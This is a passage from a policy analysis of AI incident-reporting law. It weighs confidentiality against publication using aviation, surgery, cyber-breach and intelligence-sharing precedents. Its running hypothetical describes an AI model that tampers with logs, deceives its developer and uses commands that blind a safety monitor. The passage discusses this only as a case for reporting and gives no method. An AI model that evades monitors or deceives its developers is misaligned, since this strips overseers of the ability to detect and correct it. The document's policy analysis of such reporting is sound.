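AB 1405 has more force. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must join a public register first. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the legislature removed that ban.

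The two laws make auditors tell the state a good deal about themselves and almost nothing about the companies they examine:

| | What the state receives | What the public can see | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A yearly report on the auditor's methods and on changes to its governance or funding | The criteria for designation | The law doesn't require anyone to file or publish them |
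| AB 1405 | Registration details, standards and procedures | The register, with trade secrets removed | They go to the company; the auditor keeps the records for 10 years |

Neither law specifies what an auditor may publish about a client. A draft of AB 1405 would have restricted disclosure of confidential information, but the final version leaves this to the contract. Most developers will presumably insist on approving any publication. Illinois's audit law, by contrast, requires some publication.

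The state could still see some findings indirectly. If someone complains about an auditor, the agency may obtain the information it reasonably needs to investigate, which could include part of a developer's audit file. AB 1405 has no public records exemption for such material, so the agency would have to rely on California's general exemptions to withhold it.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and expects the two laws to lead to audit requirements. If they do, legislators will have to decide who gets the findings, a decision California has so far avoided.

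### MITRE and the airlines' data

Since 2007, the non-profit research organisation MITRE has held American aviation safety data for a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. Neither the airlines nor the regulator's enforcement staff control MITRE. NASA's older system collects reports from individual pilots and others, whereas MITRE also receives bulk data from the airlines, including recordings of how their aircraft flew.

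Airlines supply the data under agreements that limit its use to safety. MITRE removes identifying details and combines the data with weather and air traffic records. A board with members from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry decides which studies to run. If many crews are descending too steeply towards the same airport, a joint government and industry team can propose a new approach path. Each airline can compare its own figures with the average, and the FAA learns about the hazard without seeing which airline's flights revealed it. The public sees only general findings.

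The same method would protect AI developers less well. Suppose a custodian reports that five equally active developers had an average of four monitoring failures per million hours of in-house use. A developer that had two can work out that the other four averaged 4.5. If three developers share their figures with each other, they can calculate the average for the remaining two. With 40 airlines, an airline could learn almost nothing about any one competitor this way.

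Under antitrust guidance issued for American health care in 1996, competitors could usually exchange price and cost data safely if a third party collected it, it was more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than 25%. Five AI developers contributing equally would have just met the five-company minimum and stayed under the 25% limit. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so a custodian of safety data can no longer rely on it.

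The FAA pays MITRE for this work, so MITRE depends on the state for funding rather than on the airlines. In April 2025, MITRE's contract to run the main public catalogue of software flaws came within about a day of expiring before another agency extended it. An administration that disliked a custodian's findings about AI could deliberately let the custodian's contract lapse. Funding the custodian through a levy on all developers, fixed by law, would be safer.

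Holding the data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found in existing aviation data more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around the airport. This doesn't show that MITRE failed, since the FAA controls the airspace and had its own data. But an AI custodian, like MITRE, would depend on someone else to order a change.

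Since 2024, MITRE has run a small scheme in which organisations share anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems. MITRE could hold more safety data, but it would need far more access to what happens inside frontier developers.

### Subpoenas

None of these bodies can promise that the state will never see its files. Courts, grand juries and legislative committees can order a private organisation to produce documents. GAO noted that INPO might have to reveal its evaluations if a party to a plant licensing case subpoenaed them. In 2008, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to shield voluntary safety reports by airline employees from families suing over a Comair crash that killed 49 people.

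A company is still better protected when officials must subpoena a document than when it files the document routinely. Officials must know enough to ask for the document, the request leaves a record, and the custodian or company can usually challenge it in court. The governor's aide couldn't read the log-tampering report out of curiosity. A legislature could strengthen these protections by requiring a judge's approval and notice to the company, or by shielding a custodian's analysis from lawsuits, as Congress did for patient safety reports.

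### Comparing the three designs

| | Industry body, such as INPO | Independent auditor | Research custodian, such as MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The body and the company | The auditor and the company | The custodian and the company |
| Who else sees it | Peers see ratings; an insurer and plant inspectors read reports | The board, and sometimes regulators | Members see averages; the regulator sees combined results |
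| What is published | Almost nothing about individual companies | A summary or redacted report, if law or contract requires it | General findings |
| Who pays | Members | Usually the company under audit | The government |
| Dependence on fees | Moderate, because leaving is costly | High | Low towards companies, high towards the state |
| Antitrust risk | High for close competitors | Low | Low to moderate |
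| Exposure to subpoenas | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a law protects the data |
| Secrecy in private hands | Severe | Least, if publication is compulsory | Considerable |

For frontier AI, the auditor looks like the best starting point. It can publish a conclusion about a named company, so it doesn't rely on anonymity, which isn't possible with only five developers. A law can also reduce its dependence on fees by changing who chooses and pays it. The Frontier Model Forum is better placed to send urgent technical warnings, because its members run the systems that need fixing. A MITRE-like custodian would become more useful as it covers more companies and incidents.

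All three reduce officials' leverage, because officials no longer hold the detailed file. They do less to address secret government decisions. If a custodian tells nobody how capable an unreleased model has become, voters know no more than they would under confidential filing, and officials don't know either.

INPO has a rule that partly deals with this. If INPO finds a defect that federal regulations require someone to report, and the utility hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC hears about it. Neither of California's new laws puts a similar duty on AI auditors. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees when they tell the attorney general that the auditor has broken that law, but not when they report that a client's model is dangerous. An auditor who found the altered logs could use Cal OES's public portal, unless its contract with the company forbade it.

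## Whether publicity makes companies report less

An agency, an auditor or a custodian can pass on only what companies tell it. The case for confidential channels therefore rests partly on the claim that companies disclose more in confidence than they would publish. But a large number of reports is of little use if hardly anyone reads them, so a test of this claim should measure both how many reports companies make and how many people read them.

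### A small model of learning

Learning depends on three quantities:

*learning = number of incidents × share reported × number of parties able to learn from each*

Suppose five developers notice 40 incidents a year between them. Twelve parties could learn from a published report: the state agency, the four other developers and seven outside research groups. All the numbers in the table are invented.

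| Arrangement | Incidents | Share reported | Parties | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency reads the reports and tells nobody | 40 | 80% | 1 | 32 |
| Agency also warns the four other developers | 40 | 80% | 5 | 160 |
| Companies publish everything they report | 40 | 20% | 12 | 96 |

Publication breaks even with confidential reporting when the published share equals the confidential share multiplied by the ratio of confidential to public readers. If the agency tells nobody, the break-even share is 80% × 1/12, or about 7%. Readers would learn more in total from three public reports a year than from 32 confidential ones, so publication does better even if it deters nine reports in ten. If the agency warns the other developers, the break-even share is 80% × 5/12, or about 33%, and companies would have to publish at least 14 of the 40.

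What the agency does with a report can therefore matter as much as how many reports it gets.

The model treats all incidents and readers as equal, which makes publication look better than it is. A company choosing what to hide will hide the worst incidents first. It may also publish accounts too vague to use, and if half the public reports are useless, both break-even shares double. The model also assumes a fixed number of incidents, but companies that must publish may look less hard for problems, as Charnock and colleagues feared, or they may become more careful and have fewer. The learning score falls in both cases, even though having fewer incidents is an improvement.

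### When the law punishes concealment

If reporting is mandatory, a company weighs the cost of reporting against the risk of getting caught. Suppose the log-tampering case clearly qualifies as a critical safety incident, and that publishing it would cost the company $20 million in lost customers and lawsuits, while a confidential filing would cost $500,000 in legal work. If the company hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that someone exposes it. The company would then lose the $20 million anyway and pay a $1 million fine, the most SB 53 allows for one violation.

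Hiding the incident has an expected cost of 20% × $21 million, or $4.2 million. That is much less than the cost of publishing and much more than the cost of filing in confidence, so this company would report the incident if the law required a confidential report but hide it if the law required publication. To make it publish, the legislature would have to raise the fine above $80 million or the chance of exposure above 95%.

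Confidentiality loses its advantage if enforcement is strong enough. If companies reported 90% of incidents under either rule, publication would score 432 and confidential reporting to an agency that shared nothing would score 36. Exposure is likely when an incident has an outside victim, such as Hugging Face in the incident involving OpenAI's agents. It is much less likely when a model edits logs that only a few employees read, and the argument for confidentiality is strongest for such incidents.

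Penalties also work only for incidents the law covers. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of American data breach laws. Where states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that changed their laws to cover these cases.

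### Pilots and NASA

Most of the evidence for confidentiality comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. *Secret is safe*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, adds that United had also told the FAA, which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

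The FAA set up a reporting programme in spring 1975. Eisenbraun (1980) says in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that many pilots feared punishment and also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near-collisions. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) says the programme received no reports in six months, while Eisenbraun mentions a light flow. The main airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

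NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to the abstract of *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. It was soon receiving more than 5,000 a year, though the designers had expected 2,000.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA can use these to ask the reporter questions, then stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA sends to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA can't use the other reports for enforcement.

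The reporter also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out four conditions under which it will not fine the person or suspend their licence:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
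- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The early immunity was broader, because one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots over two years in which the FAA completed 324. Critics replied that the FAA's own procedures were to blame for many of those, and the two sides compromised. The present waiver covers only people who file. The number of reports kept growing, to about 106,000 in 2023 according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Blanket immunity evidently wasn't essential to reporting, although air traffic has also grown and filing has become easier.

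NASA keeps reporters' identities secret but publishes some of their reports in a database that anyone can search. It removes identifying details, so an airport may appear only as "ZZZ". A monthly newsletter quotes from the reports, and NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can fix a hazard. In the model's terms, the number of reports is high and the number of readers is very high, though AOPA says that only about 7% of reports reach the public database.

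These figures can't show how much of the success is due to confidentiality, because pilots got a recipient they trusted, a promise of anonymity and a reason to file at roughly the same time. Nobody knows what share of incidents pilots report, either. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample of what happens in the air.

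A similar system that NASA runs for American railways has failed. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective. The railway system needed companies to join, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking an airline.

### Denmark's two experiments

Denmark comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity, because it removed the secrecy of reports to its aviation authority and later restored it. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal what was in the reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by a director at the authority (Christensen, 2007). Publicity also led the government's accident investigators to stop giving the authority supplementary information.

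Denmark's parliament voted unanimously in 2001 to make reporting mandatory, make disclosing a report illegal, and bar the state from prosecuting people on the basis of what they had reported. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a Danish paper for an international conference, says that flight reports rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, including many from air traffic controllers about events that had previously gone unreported. By March 2007 the total had passed 20,700.

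The fall is better evidence than the rise, because three things changed in 2001 and a duty to report might have produced most of the increase without any secrecy. In 1997, the main change seems to have been publicity. But the comparison rests on two years in one small country, and pilots may have feared that press coverage would lead to prosecution more than they feared the coverage itself. Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, blamed unwarranted prosecution for a "don't get caught" culture among controllers.

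The Danish authority does publish an anonymised report each year, which since 2004 has included its analysis and what it did in response. After reports showed aircraft straying onto runways, it ran a safety campaign, and such incidents in private flying fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006.

In both countries the protection is mainly for individuals, who could lose their licence or job. It doesn't follow that airlines or frontier developers deserve the same protection.

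### Surgeons with published death rates

Publicity can also distort what people do before there is anything to report. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in 1990, and surgeons' rates a year later, after the newspaper *Newsday* sued for them. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Hospitals could hardly conceal deaths, but surgeons could choose which patients to operate on. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon could see risks that the formula did not include.

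David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere, before and after the two states published their report cards. The patients who received bypass surgery in the two states were healthier after publication, relative to those elsewhere, which suggests that some providers were avoiding sicker patients. Costs rose, and sicker patients did worse. The economists concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

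Supporters of New York's public reporting could point to a 41% fall in the risk-adjusted death rate between 1989 and 1992. Some of that fall may have come from changes in record-keeping. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in 1995 that hospitals had begun recording many more risk factors, and the share of patients listed with chronic lung disease more than doubled. Recording more illness raises the expected number of deaths, which improves a surgeon's score even if patients' outcomes stay the same.

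AI developers could do something similar. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it, so a company that expects bad publicity has a reason to describe more of its ordinary work as testing. A developer could also run fewer of the difficult tests that tend to go wrong. The comparison with surgeons is limited, though, because the states published a score for each surgeon. An account of a single incident doesn't rank anyone, so it gives a company less reason to avoid difficult work.

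### Companies with data breaches

Frontier developers resemble large companies that suffer cyberattacks more than they resemble pilots or surgeons. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne examined whether listed American companies hid such attacks. Companies that had withheld an attack lost about 3.6% of their share value in the month it was discovered, compared with 0.7% for those that disclosed one. The gap suggests that companies withheld the more serious attacks, although investors may also have been punishing the concealment. They estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had occurred.

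The United States has since chosen both channels. Since December 2023, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has required listed companies to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies needn't give technical details that would hamper their response, and the US attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety.

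The confidential channel comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. But the duty begins only when CISA completes a rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. Listed companies therefore spent at least two years under the public duty alone, and at the end of 2025 nobody could compare what a company told the public with what it told CISA.

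Companies have not always been frank in their public disclosures. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies for playing down intrusions in earlier statements to investors. One of them, Unisys, had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions, and paid $4 million. Attackers can also expose incidents that companies haven't disclosed. In November 2023, weeks before the disclosure rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, hadn't disclosed the attack.

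A company under both duties tells investors that an attack happened and tells CISA how it happened. The log-tampering report could be split the same way.

### What carries over to AI

NASA can do without any one pilot's report, but if five AI developers have equal numbers of incidents and one stops reporting, a fifth of the information disappears. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary schemes are a good model for AI, partly because developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other schemes also rely on unions, which AI companies mostly lack. But a regulator can audit five companies far more easily than it can monitor thousands of pilots, so a duty to report should be easier to enforce in AI.

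Removing names also works less well for AI. Before aviation groups agreed to support NASA's system, they insisted that the database leave out the airline and the make and model of the aircraft. An AI report without the equivalent details would be much less useful. The draft incident form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes the model's name, version and release date, any of which would identify the developer. There are so few developers that readers might guess the company even without these details, as they might with California's yearly summary. If only three people knew about the log tampering, it would be hard to hide from the employer which engineer had reported it.

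AI companies also have more to fear from lawsuits than from publicity. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. They add that companies afraid of litigation may keep fewer records. California's records exemption keeps filings from journalists but not from the attorney general, and it doesn't protect the company's own copy in a lawsuit. A developer could reasonably regard that as little protection. This kind of confidentiality may therefore deprive the public of a good deal of information without making companies much more candid.

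The number of incidents the law covers may matter more than either. If California's definition applied to only two of the 40 incidents in the model, even perfect reporting would produce only two reports. Most lessons come from near misses, but three of SB 53's four incident categories require harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

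In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose requiring reports at first only for narrowly defined, severe events and inviting voluntary reports of lesser ones. Wei and Heim also see a place for both kinds of report. They note that one system rarely succeeds at both learning and punishment, because a company won't volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. The aviation evidence supports keeping voluntary reports confidential, especially those from individual engineers. It is much less relevant to mandatory reports, where a legislature can raise the penalty for not reporting and publish at least the company's name and what happened.

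## Whether confidential filings reach defence and intelligence agencies

Companies decide how frank to be in a confidential filing partly by guessing who else will read it. Cal OES, which coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes, has no use for a method of stopping a monitor from detecting what an AI system does, but an intelligence agency might. SB 53 allows Cal OES to share incident reports with such an agency, though there is no public evidence that it has done so.

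### The path of one filing

If the company in the log-tampering case attaches the two technical pages to its report, it will submit them through a portal on the web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit that Cal OES leads (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The center's governing statute, which FindLaw reproduces, names 16 member organisations. Four are federal: the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. Another is California's Military Department, which runs the state's National Guard. The center must also work closely with Homeland Security's own cybersecurity center and share threat information that it receives from private companies.

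The statute gives members no automatic access to the AI portal, so an FBI agent can't necessarily open the log-tampering report. But the report arrives at an office that routinely passes companies' information to federal agencies.

SB 53 then allows Cal OES or the attorney general to send the report to "the federal government". That could mean CAISI, which tests AI models, but it could equally mean the Defense Department or the CIA. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks of sharing, but the text that Counsel Stack reproduces allows them to conclude that the risks are serious and send the report anyway, without recording their reasons or telling the company. They could send only the short description and withhold the two technical pages, but SB 53 doesn't require them to.

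In an emergency, a developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the FBI, so the report might reach the federal government without passing through Cal OES.

SB 53 doesn't limit what a federal recipient does with the report. California's records exemption doesn't bind federal agencies, so if a journalist requested the federal copy under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency could withhold it only under that act's exemptions. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. Both laws govern disclosure to others, and neither stops an agency from using the report for its own purposes.

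California has set a much stricter rule for how the same center shares information about AI-related cyber threats. By 1 January 2027 the center must produce a "playbook" for sharing this information. Companies that sell AI services to the state will have to report threats and vulnerabilities in those services, and others may report them voluntarily. Information about cyber threats and defences shared under the playbook may go only to state employees and approved state contractors. California therefore couldn't lawfully forward a weakness reported under the playbook to the FBI, but it could if the company described the same weakness in a critical safety incident report.

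### Sharing rules elsewhere

Illinois copied California's sharing clause but left out employees' reports, so its officials have express permission to pass on only the incident reports. The General Assembly chose the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to receive them. As in California, only people with a "specific need to know" may see internal-use summaries.

New York's rule is looser and also covers internal-use summaries. The New York State Senate's *Reporting*, the section of the RAISE Act on these filings, suggests factors the state's AI office might consider before sharing a filing, including the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies. Most of these are reasons to share. Internal-use summaries are open to personnel "authorized to know" the information, so the office decides who can see them.

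None of the three states limits how the recipient may use a filing, requires anyone to delete it, or notifies the company that it has been passed on.

European officials face more restrictions. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires them to keep information confidential, limits what they may request, and requires them to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Its clause on sharing confidential information with other countries covers only regulatory authorities, a term that on an ordinary reading excludes foreign intelligence services.

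Article 78 has gaps too. It doesn't expressly forbid an authority from using the data for a second purpose before deleting it. It also doesn't affect authorities' rights to exchange information and issue warnings, or duties to provide information under national criminal law. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so a European intelligence service may have separate legal powers to demand the same file.

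### The case for passing reports on

Arnold and Llerena argue that most of the work is done once a company has investigated an incident and written it up, but that society gets few of the benefits if the report then stays in a state agency with little authority. They expect the federal government to take the lead whenever an AI system raises a serious national security concern, as it did with Mythos. An internal-use summary might also reveal a surprising advance in automated research, or deception that fell short of a reportable incident, which they say would be far less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

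Their argument for sharing information with governments depends on governments keeping it confidential and on the recipients having enough expertise to verify it and act on it, perhaps with help from outside auditors. It therefore best supports sending a report to an agency that can warn other developers or test the model, and does not support making the report available to every part of the federal government.

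The opposing worry is that agencies that both attack and defend computer systems have conflicting interests when they learn of a flaw. They have a defensive reason to want everyone to fix it, but also an offensive reason to want other people's systems to stay vulnerable. The NSA, which designates covered models under Executive Order 14409, both attacks and defends computer systems.

A defence or intelligence agency could use the log-tampering report in two ways. The commands might work against a foreign AI laboratory's monitors, which would give officials a reason not to warn other developers. The agency would also learn from the report that the company has a model that can hide its activity on a network. A military hacking unit might want that model, and might ask the company for a version with fewer safeguards. Repairing the monitor would make the commands less useful, but the unit might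 still want the model.

American agencies have kept software flaws for their own use before. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across Britain, relied on a Windows flaw that the NSA had exploited in secret until someone stole and published its tool. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose or keep such flaws. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the process as designed to be transparent and generally favourable to disclosure, although officials decide individual cases in secret. The process covers software flaws, which could include the weakness in the company's monitor, but not decisions about whether the military should acquire a model because a safety report made it sound useful.

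### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued rules on software flaws. The rules took effect that September and require companies doing business in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. Researchers can't publish details before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they can't release code that shows how to exploit the flaw.

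Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where these reports go:

1. The company files with the industry ministry, whose database isn't public.
2. The ministry must share the report with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team.
3. CNCERT/CC has its own flaw database, and distributes the data to partner organisations so that they can build it into security services.
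4. The partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They also include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem.

The rules require only the first two steps. The intelligence service gets access because it belongs to a partner programme whose stated purpose is defence.

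In December 2021 the industry ministry enforced the rule by suspending a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division. A researcher there had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used free software, to its maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the duty to report also covers flaws people find in other organisations' products.

They also looked for signs that the reports were helping manufacturers. CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. The new ban on publishing flaws before they were patched would explain a delay, but if the ministry had been passing the reports to manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared once the patches did. At least one foreign company filing with the ministry said that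 it received no reports about its own products in return, and that reports from researchers in China had dropped sharply. This account fits the database figures, though it comes from a single company.

The system may still help Chinese defenders. If security companies can read every report, they can program their products to detect an attack before a patch exists, which would be a considerable advantage over the American system. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that the companies have this access. Only Chinese citizens with a Chinese telephone number can use the ministry's platform, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

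A shorter reporting deadline gives an attacker more time to use a flaw before it is patched. Cary and Del Rosso cite a figure of nine days between the report of a flaw and its patch in 2018 and 2019. At that pace, a government that hears within 48 hours would know about the flaw for seven days before the patch. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline would leave six days, and California's 15-day deadline would leave none. The American forms also have no question about how to exploit a flaw, so the log-tampering report would be useful to a hacker mainly because of the two pages the company added voluntarily.

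The evidence that Chinese attackers have benefited is weaker than the evidence that the agencies have access to the filings. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, and called this a likely result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Google found that groups linked to China used more zero-days in 2025 than any other country's state-backed hackers. But they had held that position for nearly a decade, so the 2021 rule can't explain how they reached it.

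China's intelligence service also learns of flaws from other sources. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) found evidence that it was probably assessing the most dangerous flaws for use in its own operations before publishing them in a database it runs. By 2023 that database had 151 partner companies, which had agreed to supply a combined total of at least 1,955 flaws a year. Measuring the effect of the 48-hour rule would require tracing attacks back to particular filings. The Chinese case does establish that a report can pass from a civilian ministry to an intelligence service through a chain of bodies that all have defensive duties.

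### The American sharing act of 2015

The United States also passes companies' data to defence and intelligence bodies under a published law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) describes the law as creating a structure for the government to collect and distribute threat information.

A company that detects an attack can send technical signs of the attack, such as the address the attacker used, to the Department of Homeland Security. It must first remove personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat. The department then automatically forwards the data to the Departments of Commerce, Defense (which includes the NSA), Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The president can allow another agency to also receive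 data directly from companies, but the act doesn't allow the president to choose the Defense Department or the NSA.

Congress thus had a civilian agency receive the data first but did not keep it from other agencies, relying on the act's list of permitted uses to limit what they did with it. The list includes defending against attacks, preventing deaths and serious economic harm, and investigating a few crimes, such as espionage and theft of trade secrets. It does not include breaking into foreign networks. Senator Ron Wyden voted against the act and called it a surveillance bill by another name, because he thought its privacy protections were too weak.

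These limits might cover part of an AI filing. The act's definition of a threat indicator includes a method of defeating a security control, and states, like companies, can share indicators. If Cal OES used the 2015 act to send Homeland Security the commands that blinded the monitor, the federal limits on use would probably apply to those commands. The limits wouldn't apply to a statement that the model had deceived its developer, or to an account of how much research it does unsupervised. A federal agency would learn more about what the model can do from those passages, and could use them as it liked.

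The act is also close to expiring. It lapsed in autumn 2025, and the renewal that followed ran only until 30 January 2026. On 3 February President Trump signed an extension to 30 September, which applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. (The act shares its initials with the federal cybersecurity agency.) DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that a September package would extend the act to 11 December 2026.

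*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported on 2 November that 35 business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal of the 2015 information-sharing act to the annual defence bill. The groups argue that AI can now find and exploit flaws at machine speed, so defenders need to share information faster. The House version of the bill includes the renewal, but the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't support a long extension without new restrictions on the cybersecurity agency, whose past work on disinformation he considers a threat to free speech. A state that used the 2015 act to protect its AI filings would therefore depend on a law that Congress has been renewing for months at a time.

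### Safeguards for a filing that travels

A legislature could replace "the federal government" with a list of agencies. If SB 53 named only CAISI and the FBI, Cal OES couldn't send the log-tampering report directly to the Pentagon. However, China's rules name the bodies with which the industry ministry must share reports, and the intelligence service, which isn't one of them, still gets the data from a recipient's partner. A list works only if the recipients promise not to pass the report to anyone who isn't on it.

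A purpose limit on AI filings, like the one in the 2015 act, would deal more directly with the fear that agencies will exploit what they read. The NSA could use the log-tampering commands to protect government systems and warn other developers, but not to break into a foreign laboratory. In China a purpose limit would probably have changed little, since no independent court could enforce it against the intelligence service. American courts are independent, but they would rarely hear of a violation inside a classified operation.

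Logs make violations easier to find. Cary and Del Rosso had to reconstruct the Chinese route from membership lists and archived web pages. With a log of each transfer, an inspector could have found the same route much faster, provided China allowed the inspection. The 2015 act requires federal agencies to have audit capabilities and penalties for officials who knowingly misuse the data. SB 53 requires neither, and its yearly summary doesn't have to mention transfers. Cal OES could safely publish the number of reports it sends to each federal agency. If it disclosed that it had sent one report to the Department of Defense, voters would learn something important but get little help in guessing which of five companies had filed it.

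Notifying the company before a transfer would matter most in California, where the developer could correct an error, ask Cal OES to hold back the two technical pages, or go to court before the report left the state. Notice would add little under the 2015 act, because companies that use the channel can already read where their data will go. The foreign company in China knew where it had sent its own reports, but nobody told it about flaws that other people had found in its products. An AI law could address this by requiring any agency that receives a report of a shared weakness to warn the affected developers by a fixed date, even if another part of the government would prefer to keep the weakness secret for its own use.

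## Whether secrecy helps companies capture their regulators

Regulatory capture can lead an agency to do too little with a confidential report, even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose a Cal OES reviewer reads the log-tampering report and doubts that the repair works. She calls the company, whose engineers spend an hour explaining why it does. No rival engineer or outside researcher has read the report, so nobody offers her a different view, and she closes the case.

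An official may accept a company's confidential safety report without demanding an independent test. If she is wrong to do so, hardly anyone can find out, because outsiders can't compare what the company reported with how the government responded. Demanding a test would mean weeks of argument with the company's lawyers, while accepting the company's word brings her no public criticism. She may also hope to work there one day, or like the engineers after years of dealing with them. Publishing the report would bring in other opinions and expose a lenient decision to criticism, but it would do less to reduce the influence of her hopes for a job.

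### The enforcement game

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the best-known remedy in *Tripartism* (1991) and developed it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They start from the political scientist John Scholz's game about a factory that has to reduce its sulphur pollution. The factory can cooperate by looking for the most effective way to clean its emissions, or it can evade the rules. The agency can be flexible and overlook technical breaches if the results are good, or it can be strict and insist on every rule. The table shows how much sulphur the factory removes in a year and what it pays.

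| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Factory cooperates | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Evading saves the factory $1 million, and being strict gets the agency another 25 tons removed, whatever the other side does. So if they meet only once, the factory evades and the agency is strict. The result is 75 tons removed for $3 million, which is worse for both than the 100 tons for $2 million they could have had.

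If the factory and the regulator meet every year, each can cooperate as long as the other does and retaliate when the other stops. Evading the rules would then save the factory $1 million this year but cost it an extra $1 million in every later year of hostility. With these figures, cooperation can last if both sides give next year's results more than half as much weight as this year's.

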